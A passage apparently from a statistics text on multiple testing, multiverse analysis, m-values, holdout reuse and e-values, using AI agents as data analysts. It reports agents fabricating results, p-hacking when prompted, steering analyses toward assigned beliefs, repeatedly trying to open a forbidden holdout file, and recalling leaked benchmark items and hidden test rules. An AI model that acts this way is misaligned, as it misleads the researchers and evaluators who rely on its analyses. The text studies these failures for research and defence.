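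## Comparing the result with other defensible analyses

Most of the corrections in the last section require a count of the tests, or at least a search that someone can rerun, and often nobody has either. A reader who has the data can still run other reasonable analyses and check whether the reported result is typical of their results. This takes work, but it doesn't require knowing what the author tried.

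### Many teams, one dataset

The most direct way to learn how much a result depends on the choice of analysis is to give the same data to other analysts. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant relationship. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference, and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. A reader who saw only the highest estimate would think the increase in odds was about six times as large as the median estimate implies.

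In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams data from a survey covering many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Alizadeh and colleagues later gave coding agents the same task. Of the 161 researchers in the 73 teams, 83% had taught data analysis and 70% had published on the topic or on a relevant method. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues had recorded every step of each team's work and expected these records to explain most of the differences, but they explained very little. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives the unexplained share of the variance as 95.2%.

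These researchers had no particular reason to prefer one answer, so p-hacking probably doesn't explain the spread in their results. But someone who does want a particular answer can choose from the same range of results.

Critics think the two studies overstate the problem. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that Breznau's teams tested several hypotheses. They could pair two measures of immigration with six of policy support, on subjects from pensions to housing, which gives twelve combinations before anyone chooses a model. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and argued that the teams had understood a vague question in different ways. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question, the results varied much less. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply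 to Engzell*, agreed that careful specification matters, but said they had meant to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a stated hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it.

Whether Engzell's point is an objection depends on how broad the reported claim is. If a paper claims that immigration undermines support for the welfare state, readers should know that the answer differs between pensions and housing. Analyses of pensions are irrelevant if the paper claims only that a larger foreign-born population lowers support for public housing. Similarly, "people who skip breakfast have more migraines" covers people who skip it every day and people who skip it only on Sundays, so finding more migraines in just one of these groups does not support the general claim.

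### Running every combination

Few researchers can recruit 29 teams to analyze their data, so Silberzahn and colleagues advise running all the defensible analyses themselves, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Sara Steegen and her co-authors proposed this in 2016 as *multiverse analysis*. The analyst lists the decisions that the research question leaves open and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination, and reports all the results.

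For the breakfast link, the health service might choose five definitions of skipping breakfast, four ways of counting migraines, five sets of variables to adjust for, and four rules for excluding people. Combining these gives 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 analyses, which a computer can run in minutes.

*Specification curve analysis*, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published in 2020, adds three things. First, it includes an analysis only if it is a sensible test of the hypothesis, is statistically valid, and doesn't duplicate another. Second, it graphs the estimates from smallest to largest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. A reader can see, for example, that all the strong results come from one definition of migraine. Third, it tests all the estimates together. The analyst reruns all 400 analyses on several hundred shuffled copies of the data, much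 as in the last section's correction for overlapping tests. If the median estimate from the real data is higher than almost all the medians from shuffled data, the analyses together show a stronger effect than luck would be likely to produce.

The joint test is necessary because all 400 analyses use the same questionnaire answers. If 300 of them are significant, all 300 results may be due to the same chance in who filled in the questionnaire.

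### Giving the task to AI analysts

A hand-written multiverse includes only the options that one analyst thinks of. AI agents are a cheaper substitute for the many teams. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running survey of American voters. To avoid Engzell's problem, they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected about a third, for faults such as inventing results or recalling a published answer from training. Among the 3,303 runs that passed, some analyses of the voter survey still found a positive effect and others a negative one.

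Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. One version described the hypothesis as implausible, one was neutral and one described it as plausible. A fourth asked for specifications that supported the hypothesis, within normal practice, and a fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most sceptical on the voter survey, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected over half of the runs under the last two sets of instructions, but this only partly reduced the gap.

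In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, beliefs alone had a large effect. There were twenty agents for each belief on each question, all instructed to use their best statistical judgment. On the immigration question, they estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants. The estimates of agents with favourable and unfavourable views differed by an average of 0.020, or two percentage points. Among 42 of Breznau's human teams, the gap between those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other was 0.028.

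Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures in one dataset among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The agents still disagreed in line with their beliefs, by 0.008, which was 40% of the gap on the real data. All of the gap on the shuffled data must have come from the agents' choices.

The prompts probably explain part of the difference from Bertran and colleagues' result. Miao prompted each agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round, and described the agent as trusting its own judgment about which findings were credible. That is a stronger push than a remark that a hypothesis seems plausible.

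### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see where the disagreement came from. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as they tried different analyses, and it grew again when each agent picked its final report. Both the later rounds and the final choice added substantially to the gap on all four questions.

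Two agents on the immigration question got nearly the same small negative estimate from a simple model. The one opposed to immigration treated it as a finding, while the one in favour suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and adjusted for them. Either response would seem reasonable in a paper. Across the experiment, agents in favour of immigration more often measured it by yearly arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and less often by the share of residents who were foreign-born, which tended to give negative ones.

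Disclosing every analysis is not always enough, because the exploration itself is biased. A reader given all hundred specifications from one of these agents could correct for its choice of which one to report, but the full set would still be skewed towards the agent's belief.

Reviewers had little chance of noticing. They were asked whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, and usually one could, so most of the final reports passed (86% with the AI reviewer and 78% with a majority of the human reviewers). The AI reviewer's pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly on any question.

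### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the defensible alternatives. They call it the *m-value*, short for multiverse value. Let t₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate divided by its standard error. Let Π be a probability distribution over defensible analyses, which describes how likely an analyst is to choose each one, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn from Π and run on the actual data. Then

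m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

The two probabilities are the shares of analyses with results at least as low and at least as high as the reported one. The formula doubles the smaller share, as in a two-sided p-value, because a result could have been extreme in either direction. Unlike a p-value, which is based on the results the same analysis could give on new data, an m-value is based on the results of other analyses of the same data.

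Suppose the health service runs its 400 analyses, gives each the same weight, and finds that 8 of them, including the agent's, show a link between skipping breakfast and migraine at least as strong as the one reported. The smaller share is 8/400 = 0.02, so m = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04.

If someone picks a single analysis at random from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be 0.04 or less 4% of the time. Searching makes such low values more common. If an agent draws five analyses at random and reports the one with the strongest positive link, the probability that it falls in the top 2% is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With a hundred analyses, the probability is 87%. A low m-value therefore gives some reason to suspect a search, even when there is no log.

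The link could still be real. All 400 analyses might show more migraines among people who skip breakfast, with the agent's analysis showing the largest difference. In that case, the middle of the range would be a better estimate than the reported figure.

An ordinary m-value is less reassuring than it seems, because it doesn't account for the other 199 associations in the survey. If the breakfast link is an accident of who answered the questionnaire, most of the 400 analyses may show it, because they all use the same data. Miao and colleagues label a result with a low p-value and an unremarkable m-value a "robust signal", but that label could be badly wrong for the best of 200 associations. The m-value addresses only the choice among analyses of one hypothesis, so the choice among hypotheses still needs the corrections in the last section.

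For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built Π from the agents' own work, a procedure they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. Sixty runs (twenty each by agents for immigration, against it and with no stated view) produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. This cost about $100. About 71% of the approved specifications gave negative estimates, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive. This range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis mattered more than which people were sampled.

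They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by Breznau's human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the same distribution, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues think this is consistent with substantial selective reporting. It would also happen if people use some methods that agents do not.

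### Whether agents cover the possibilities

About one in five of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that Miao's agents had not used. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found a larger gap with a different kind of data. They gave 150 Claude Code agents every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, following the design of an earlier study in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses on shared data.

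The agents disagreed, often because of a single choice. Those who measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in their estimates. But all 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data for all six hypotheses, whereas 58% of teams in the human study measured relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to use trend lines.

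The choice of analysis also varies by model. Every agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 used one standard statistic to measure market efficiency, while 87% of those on its Sonnet 4.6 used another. In a check with OpenAI's Codex, 34 of 35 agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

These habits can determine an m-value. The only Codex agent that used dollars estimated growth of 5.8% a year. With the same data and analysis, that estimate is ordinary among the Claude agents but was probably the highest among the Codex agents, which would give it an m-value of 2 × 1/35, or about 0.06.

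Miao and colleagues tested whether the choice of agent mattered by rebuilding their reference distribution with Codex. The two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This suggests that the choice between those two agents matters little, but a method that both agents overlook would be missing from both versions.

Letting agents consult one another does not help. When Gao and Xiao gave their agents written reviews by other agents, 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. When the agents instead saw the five top-rated reports, the spread among those that settled on the same kind of measure fell by 80% to 99%, mostly through copying. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars, without giving an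 analytical reason. Agreement reached by copying is poor evidence that the shared answer is right.

### Deciding what is defensible

Gao and Xiao later designed a system that lists the possible choices once instead of sampling them from many agents. One agent reads a published paper and its data and writes down every decision and option it can find. Before the system computes any estimates, a second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the significance test. A third runs the surviving combinations, and a fourth checks the third agent's code.

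They applied this system to ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per study. For each study, they calculated the share of specifications that gave a significant result in the published direction. In two studies, no specification did. For the strongest results in two others, the shares were 67% and 78%.

The ratings depended on which model made them. A model from another company repeated the whole exercise, and although neither model made an obvious error, they disagreed on 34% of the options that both had considered and reached different overall verdicts on four of the ten studies. In one study, no specifications survived under the first model's significance test, but 38% survived under the second model's, which the first had also rated as worth reporting. In another, the share rose from 10% to 46% because the second model did not consider a control variable that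 the first had included in every specification.

Choosing which analyses count as defensible is therefore also a judgment, and it could reasonably be made in different ways. The models mostly agreed where textbooks give a settled answer, but those are the cases where a reader least needs a multiverse. In other cases, a reader can identify the choices that cause the disagreement and ask someone who knows the subject. The health service has to decide questions such as whether someone who has only coffee in the morning has skipped breakfast, rather than approve all 400 analyses one at a time.

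### When the unusual analysis is right

Counting analyses works best when they are about equally good. Some people wake up with a migraine, feel sick and skip breakfast, so the headache may cause the missed meal. Suppose the survey asked when each habit and complaint began, but only eight of 400 analyses use those answers to exclude people whose migraines started before they stopped eating breakfast. These eight would probably show a much weaker link than the rest and have low m-values, although they are the best test of the claim that skipping breakfast causes migraine. The other 392 agree partly because they all include people whose migraines came first.

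Gao and Xiao describe a published study that reported that an action changed a later outcome. Of 192 specifications, 91 supported this finding. In 90 of those 91, the supposed effect also appeared before the action had taken place, so something else must have produced at least part of it. The one design that did well on this check gave an estimate close to zero.

A multiverse can also easily fill up with flawed analyses. Suppose an analysis requires ten decisions, each with one sound option and one that looks acceptable but isn't. Only one of the 1,024 combinations is sound throughout. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, whose criticism Balaji and colleagues discuss, warned that a multiverse whose alternatives nobody has justified can become an analytic "black hole", in which a correct result would disappear along with the evidence that it was correct.

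An author whose result has a low m-value should therefore have the chance to explain why their analysis is better than the others. The explanation has to concern the method. For example, a reader can assess the reason "We excluded people whose migraines came first because the headaches may cause the missed meals" without knowing the result, and it would be just as good a reason if the link had turned out stronger.

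### Choosing the alternatives selectively

Many papers already include a small multiverse, a robustness section showing that the result survives a few changes to the analysis. The authors choose which changes to show. In five of the ten studies that Gao and Xiao examined, the paper explicitly claimed robustness that its own data did not support. One paper stated that a stricter way of calculating standard errors made no difference, but every main result lost significance under it. Gao and Xiao draw no conclusions about the authors' motives. The choices most able to overturn a result were mostly ones that the papers did not discuss.

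A larger multiverse is open to the same manipulation. If an agent added forty near-copies of its breakfast analysis, with slightly different age groups and equally strong results, 48 of 440 analyses would be at least as extreme as the reported one, and m would rise from 0.04 to 0.22. If the agent instead found a reason to exclude 200 of the analyses with weaker results, m would rise to 0.08. Someone who wanted to discredit the finding could add 400 analyses with weak results and lower m to 0.02.

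The rule against duplicates in specification curve analysis is meant to stop the first trick. All of the tricks are harder to use if whoever draws up the list has not seen the results, as in Gao and Xiao's system. Even so, they had to revise one of their own tests. In a study of a policy change, all 216 specifications showed a positive effect. To test the curve as a whole, the system reran the analysis with false start dates for the policy. The first set of dates gave a p-value of at least 0.09. The agent reviewing the code objected that many of these comparisons included the real date, and with dates further away the p-value was 0.035. The objection was sensible, and Gao and Xiao report both figures, but a reader who saw only the second would not have known that another set of dates had been tried.

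A fixed list can also omit choices by accident. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 decisions found in Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the prepared categories. ForkSCOPE, the tool Balaji and colleagues built, makes its list from the code that the agents wrote. It shows reviewers which choices account for the variation but hides which way each option moves the result, so that they have to judge the options on their merits.

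The same idea could apply to a question with no dataset, such as whether to change careers. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) proposes varying the assumptions and values behind a language model's answer and showing which of them lead to which conclusion. This is harder than varying a data analysis, where the steps from raw data to result suggest what to vary. With an open question, it is unclear even what kinds of decision to vary.

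## Testing the result on data the search never used

The health service could avoid most of this reconstruction by testing the breakfast link on people whose answers the agent never saw. The agent's original result had the form T(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the specification φ depended on the survey answers *y*. A test on new answers *y*′ has the form T(*y*′; φ(*y*)), so the specification still depends on the first survey but not on the new answers. If there is no link, the new p-value will be 0.05 or less 5% of the time, however many tests the agent ran on the first survey, including any in abandoned sessions.

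Testing on data the search never used is useful because the search history is often lost. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a typical pipeline does not record the comparisons that an agent discarded.

A finding by Du and Chung's agents shows how a larger test can make up for not knowing how many settings were tried. The agents were studying a model that answers questions about images, and they found that halving the output of part of its last two layers raised its score from 28 correct answers out of 40 to 35. If they had tried a hundred equally good settings whose scores varied independently, the best would have beaten the average by about seven answers through luck alone. The gap would be smaller for settings scored on the same 40 questions, because their scores vary less. Someone could count the settings by reading the published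 dialogues. But Du and Chung also report that the improvement held on other models and a larger set of questions, and if the agents didn't use those to choose the setting, the number they tried hardly matters.

A result from new data needs no correction for multiple testing only if the agent tests one hypothesis with one analysis and the data influenced neither. If the agent sends its twenty best associations to a second survey, the service must correct for twenty tests, though not for the original thousand. If nobody decides who counts as skipping breakfast until the new answers arrive, those answers can influence the analysis. If the agent used the new answers to choose the hypothesis, they cannot provide an independent test of it.

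### What a second survey would settle

Assuming one of the 200 links was real, the odds that it was the breakfast link were about 4 to 1. Suppose the second survey has 80% power at the 0.05 level. A significant result is then 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the breakfast link is real as if it is not, so it would raise the odds to about 64 to 1. A nonsignificant result is 0.2/0.95 = 0.21 times as likely if the link is real as if it is not, so it would lower the odds to about 0.85 to 1.

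A link that fails the test on new data is still almost as likely to be real as not, because one in five real links would fail too. The health service would need a larger survey or a second failed test to reject the link with any confidence.

The odds that the hypothesis is true still depend on the search history, even though the new p-value doesn't. A reader who took account of the agent's p-value being exactly 0.001 started from a probability of 28%, and one success on the new data raises that to 86%. A reader who started from odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, reaches 98%. After two successes they are at 99% and 99.9%, so their disagreement about the original search no longer matters.

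The second survey is hard to plan because the search exaggerated the link. The agent's estimate was 3.3 standard errors from zero. If that estimate were accurate, a new survey with about 72% as many respondents as the first would have 80% power to detect the link. If the real link is half as strong, that survey would have only 29% power, and failing to detect the link would lower the odds that it is real only from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1. To have 80% power to detect the weaker link, the health service would need nearly three times as many respondents as the first survey had.

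### Splitting the data, or replicating the study

A health service that can't afford another survey could have split the first one, letting the agent search one half and keeping the other for a single test. Splitting reduces statistical power. Suppose the one real link is strong enough to have an 80% chance of reaching p = 0.001 in the full survey, and the other 199 associations are unrelated and independent. With all the data and a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests, the service would detect the real link about 68% of the time. With the split, the link has about a 48% chance of being the best result in the search half, and then an 83% chance of passing at 0.05 in the other half, so the service detects it about 40% of the time. Testing the best five associations at 0.01 each in the second half raises this to about 47%.

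Correction is therefore the better choice when someone can count the tests, but splitting the data is better when the search was too improvised for that, because splitting works whatever the agent did with the first half of the data.

The data has to be split before the search. If the service splits the survey now, after the agent has searched all of it, the second half will contain part of the chance pattern that made the breakfast link stand out. If the link has a p-value of 0.001 in the full data, a random half will show p < 0.05 in the same direction about 70% of the time, whether or not the link is real.

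Two halves of one survey also share its faults. If migraines make people miss breakfast, or if the question about headaches is confusing, both halves will show the same misleading association. New respondents answering the same questionnaire won't reveal this either, although they do guard against a chance finding, as the new collisions did with the 750 GeV bump. An independent replication, in which another team measures breakfast and migraine its own way, is a stronger check, but it is more likely to fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a different definition of breakfast. If several teams try and only the successful one publishes, the published replication has itself been selected from several attempts.

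Fresh data of the same kind cannot establish the mechanism. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) accepts that testing an agent's output on held-out data is enough for many applications, but it found errors of mechanism that appeared only when the researchers changed the conditions. No agent working without a prescribed method changed the conditions to test its own claim. In the breakfast example, the obvious change is to assign people at random to eat breakfast or skip it, which an agent with only a dataset cannot do. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts such an agent, which can only rework data that somebody else collected, with a coding agent, which can run its program and see it fail.

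### How a holdout wears out

*Holdout data* are data kept away from the search and used to test what it found. Because they are expensive, people use them more than once. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their dataset had 20,000 records, each with 10,000 numerical attributes and a yes-or-no label assigned at random, so nothing could predict the label better than chance. The analyst used half the records for training and the other half as a holdout. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, checked each on the holdout, kept those that correlated in the same direction there, and combined them in a vote to predict the label.

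With 500 attributes in the vote, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. Its true accuracy was 50%.

The figure is easy to reconstruct. To survive, an attribute had to have a correlation of at least one standard deviation, in the same direction, in both halves. Luck gets about 500 of the 10,000 attributes through. Each survivor agrees with the holdout labels slightly, with an average correlation of about 0.015, and a vote of 500 adds these accidents together:

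Φ(500 × 0.015/√500) = Φ(0.34) = 0.63.

The analyst never trained the classifier on the holdout, but using the holdout to approve attributes one at a time was enough to fit the classifier to chance patterns in that data.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data. When the analyst wants to check a figure, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program calculates it on both sets. If the results differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus some random noise), the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the sets roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program returns no more results.

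The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database while hiding whether any particular person is in it. If no single record has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't learn much from them about chance patterns in that particular sample. In the simulation, Thresholdout's reported accuracy stayed within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When 20 of the attributes really were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

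The guarantee requires much more holdout data than the experiment used. By the paper's formula, keeping 1,000 answers within 0.04 of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of one takes about 11 million records. The experiment had 10,000 and used settings below those the proof requires.

A second method in the same paper is easier to apply by hand. Suppose the holdout returns only "pass" or "fail". Ten answers can form 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead the analyst to at most 1,024 different final hypotheses, and dividing the threshold by 1,024 corrects for all of them. An exact score reveals far more than a pass or fail, which is why public leaderboards use up their test data quickly. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, had given out about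 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent programs each had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best would score about 69%.

### The test sets that lasted

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two famous collections of labelled pictures. Machine-learning researchers had been tuning models on them for almost ten years, so they had reason to expect poor results on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedures to build a new test set for each. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet ones.

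The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, whereas overfitting to the old images would have hurt them most, because they came after the most tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods went from 85.6% to 73.1%. The models' ranking hardly changed on either dataset, and each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

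Part of that difficulty was a selection effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues re-examined the new ImageNet images in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Recht's team had matched these images to the old ones by how often human annotators agreed with the label. Because each image had few annotators, some hard images scored high enough by chance to be included. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

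Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants in these competitions see their scores on one test set throughout, and a second set, used once, decides the winner. The study found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". One reason may be that competing models make similar mistakes. Mania et al. (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, showed that the predictions of ImageNet models agree much more than their accuracy alone would suggest, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. As with the overlapping specifications in the survey, thousands of similar models amount to far fewer independent tries.

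In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the old images and collected better labels for them. With the new labels, recent models' gains were substantially smaller than with the original ones, which suggests that the models had also overfitted somewhat to quirks of the original labelling. Testing on new images labelled the same way would not have revealed this.

These findings are reassuring about people who tune image classifiers and submit the results. They are weaker evidence about an analyst like the one in Dwork's simulation, who used the holdout to choose each ingredient. An agent can behave like that analyst for thousands of steps.

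### Evidence that can be multiplied

A single test on new data often gives no clear answer, so researchers naturally run another. This is a problem for ordinary p-values because they run the second test only when the first was disappointing or promising. E-values, introduced earlier with the corrections, were designed for this case.

The factors for the second survey, 16 for a success and 0.21 for a failure, are already e-values because they average 1 if there is no link. In that case the survey succeeds 5% of the time and fails 95% of the time, and 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1. Suppose the health service runs one survey that succeeds, another that fails, and then, unsure, a third that succeeds. The product of the factors starts at 16, falls to 16 × 0.21 = 3.4, and rises to 3.4 × 16 = 54. To keep the chance of a false claim below 5%, the health service can declare the link real once the product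 reaches 1/0.05 = 20, so it can do so after the third survey.

At most one in twenty series of surveys with no link can reach the threshold of 20, because otherwise those series alone would push the average above 1. Choosing when to stop doesn't raise the average, for the same reason that a gambler at a fair table can't expect to profit by choosing when to go home. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) developed the theory around this betting interpretation in *Safe Testing*. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that a different scientist, encouraged by the first result, can run the follow-up.

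This flexibility reduces power. One success gives an e-value of 16, below the threshold of 20, although the same result would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05. Converting p-values into e-values reduces power further. With the formula E = 0.5/√*p*, a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) calls such conversions usually suboptimal and prefers e-values designed for the problem.

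The guarantee also holds only if the product includes every survey, because a service that leaves out its failures is again selecting favorable results. The surveys must test the same claim, and *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that this is rarely exactly true, since populations and outcomes change from one study to the next. If the first survey counts coffee as breakfast and the third doesn't, a large product shows only that at least one of the two versions of the claim is probably right.

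### Agents that try to refute a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses this kind of accumulation. POPPER starts from a general hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signalling protein), and tries to refute the claim that there is no such connection.

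In each round, a design agent proposes something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and absent if it is false. It is given the table and column names and the results of earlier rounds, but none of the data. Another model rates how directly the proposed test bears on the hypothesis and discards weak proposals. An execution agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running product. With a permitted error rate of 10%, it accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10.

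For ZAP70, the first test found nothing (p = 1), leaving the total at 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which multiplied the total by 5.33 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, which multiplied the total by about 23, and the final total was 30.78. The total comes to 30.78 only if the system counted the failed third test as 0.5, the same as finding nothing, which is the cautious choice.

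Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no hypothesis could be true. They used one collection of published hypotheses from several fields and two sets of hypotheses about genes. They set the permitted error rate at 10% throughout.

| | Published hypotheses | Genes and interleukin-2 | Genes and interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
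| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method instead | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER, true hypotheses accepted | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

The relevance check matters because the arithmetic counts a successful test toward the hypothesis even if the test can succeed for reasons unrelated to ZAP70. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%. Newer models would probably do better, but that isn't guaranteed by the mathematics, which holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant, and the model supplies both. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, the most common cause was misreading a p-value.

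POPPER controls the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If the health service used it to test all 200 associations, one of them real, it would accept about 20 false ones and have roughly a 60% chance of accepting the real one. If the service tested only the breakfast link, on data the first agent had not searched, an acceptance would multiply the odds that the link is real by about 0.6/0.1 = 6, raising them from 4:1 to 24:1.

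### Test data the agent has already seen

That proviso is easy to break. A coding agent usually starts by loading the file it was given, and if that file includes the holdout rows, the agent may summarise them, plot them or choose its definitions from them before anyone mentions a split. Telling the agent to leave those rows alone is weak protection: Sargsyan's agent tried to open its forbidden file every time. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a firmer arrangement, in which the evaluator controls which data reach the agent's script, and the holdout need not exist while the search is running. It warns that a holdout consulted repeatedly, with revisions in between, becomes part of the search. For the survey, someone at the health service would keep the new answers elsewhere, receive one finished script and run it once.

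Removing the test file doesn't help if the model was trained on the data. The evidence from image classifiers doesn't apply here, because language models learn from text collected across the web, where many test sets are available. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and found that it contained 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and 32.6% of a set of school science questions.

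Some models' scores drop much more than others' on new data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes a test of models on 1,205 new problems commissioned in the style of a popular arithmetic test. Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more direct evidence of leakage. Its experimenters gave four publicly available models a test question with some solved examples and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test this way, in one case copying a spelling mistake from the original solution. When the experimenters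 counted every such item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This adjustment is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points, so leakage on this scale is avoidable.

Agents can recall hidden test rules too. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach without stating how high or low each voice could go. When the experimenters prompted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked.

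The health service would have the same problem if its survey were public. Withholding half the respondents' data from the agent would not help if it had already learned from papers based on all of them. A second survey, of people nobody has yet written about, would avoid this.

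## Fixing the hypothesis and the analysis in advance

A second survey tests the breakfast link fairly only if nobody uses the new answers to decide how to run the test. The health service could promise this, but readers could not check the promise without *preregistration*, in which researchers file a dated public record of their hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data. Anyone can later compare that record with the published paper. A modern plan fixes the whole specification in advance, including the property under test that Peirce's rule covered.

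### What a plan has to fix

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, compared published psychology studies with the plans behind them. To allow this comparison, a plan had to state the hypothesis or research question, the variables and how they would be measured, the sample size, the procedure and the statistical model. The researchers also checked the rules for excluding participants, and many studies departed from the rules they had planned. The plan had to be public, permanent, time-stamped, closed to later editing and held by a third party, and it had to be clear which version was final. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted exist for this purpose. AsPredicted's form has eight fields, and the first is for stating whether anyone has already collected the data.

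A plan is specific enough if two people working independently would use it to calculate the same number from the same data. One plan in Claesen's sample listed possible predictors for a regression without saying which would go into the final model, so the authors could report any combination of them without departing from the plan.

For the breakfast link, the service could file this before sending out the second survey:

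| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Origin of the hypothesis | An AI agent found the link in the first survey after running 1,000 tests. The second survey has not started. |
| Hypothesis | Adults who skip breakfast are more likely to report migraine than adults who eat it. |
| Skipping breakfast | No food before 11 a.m. on at least five days of a usual week. Coffee alone counts as skipping. |
| Migraine | At least one headache with nausea or sensitivity to light in the past 30 days. |
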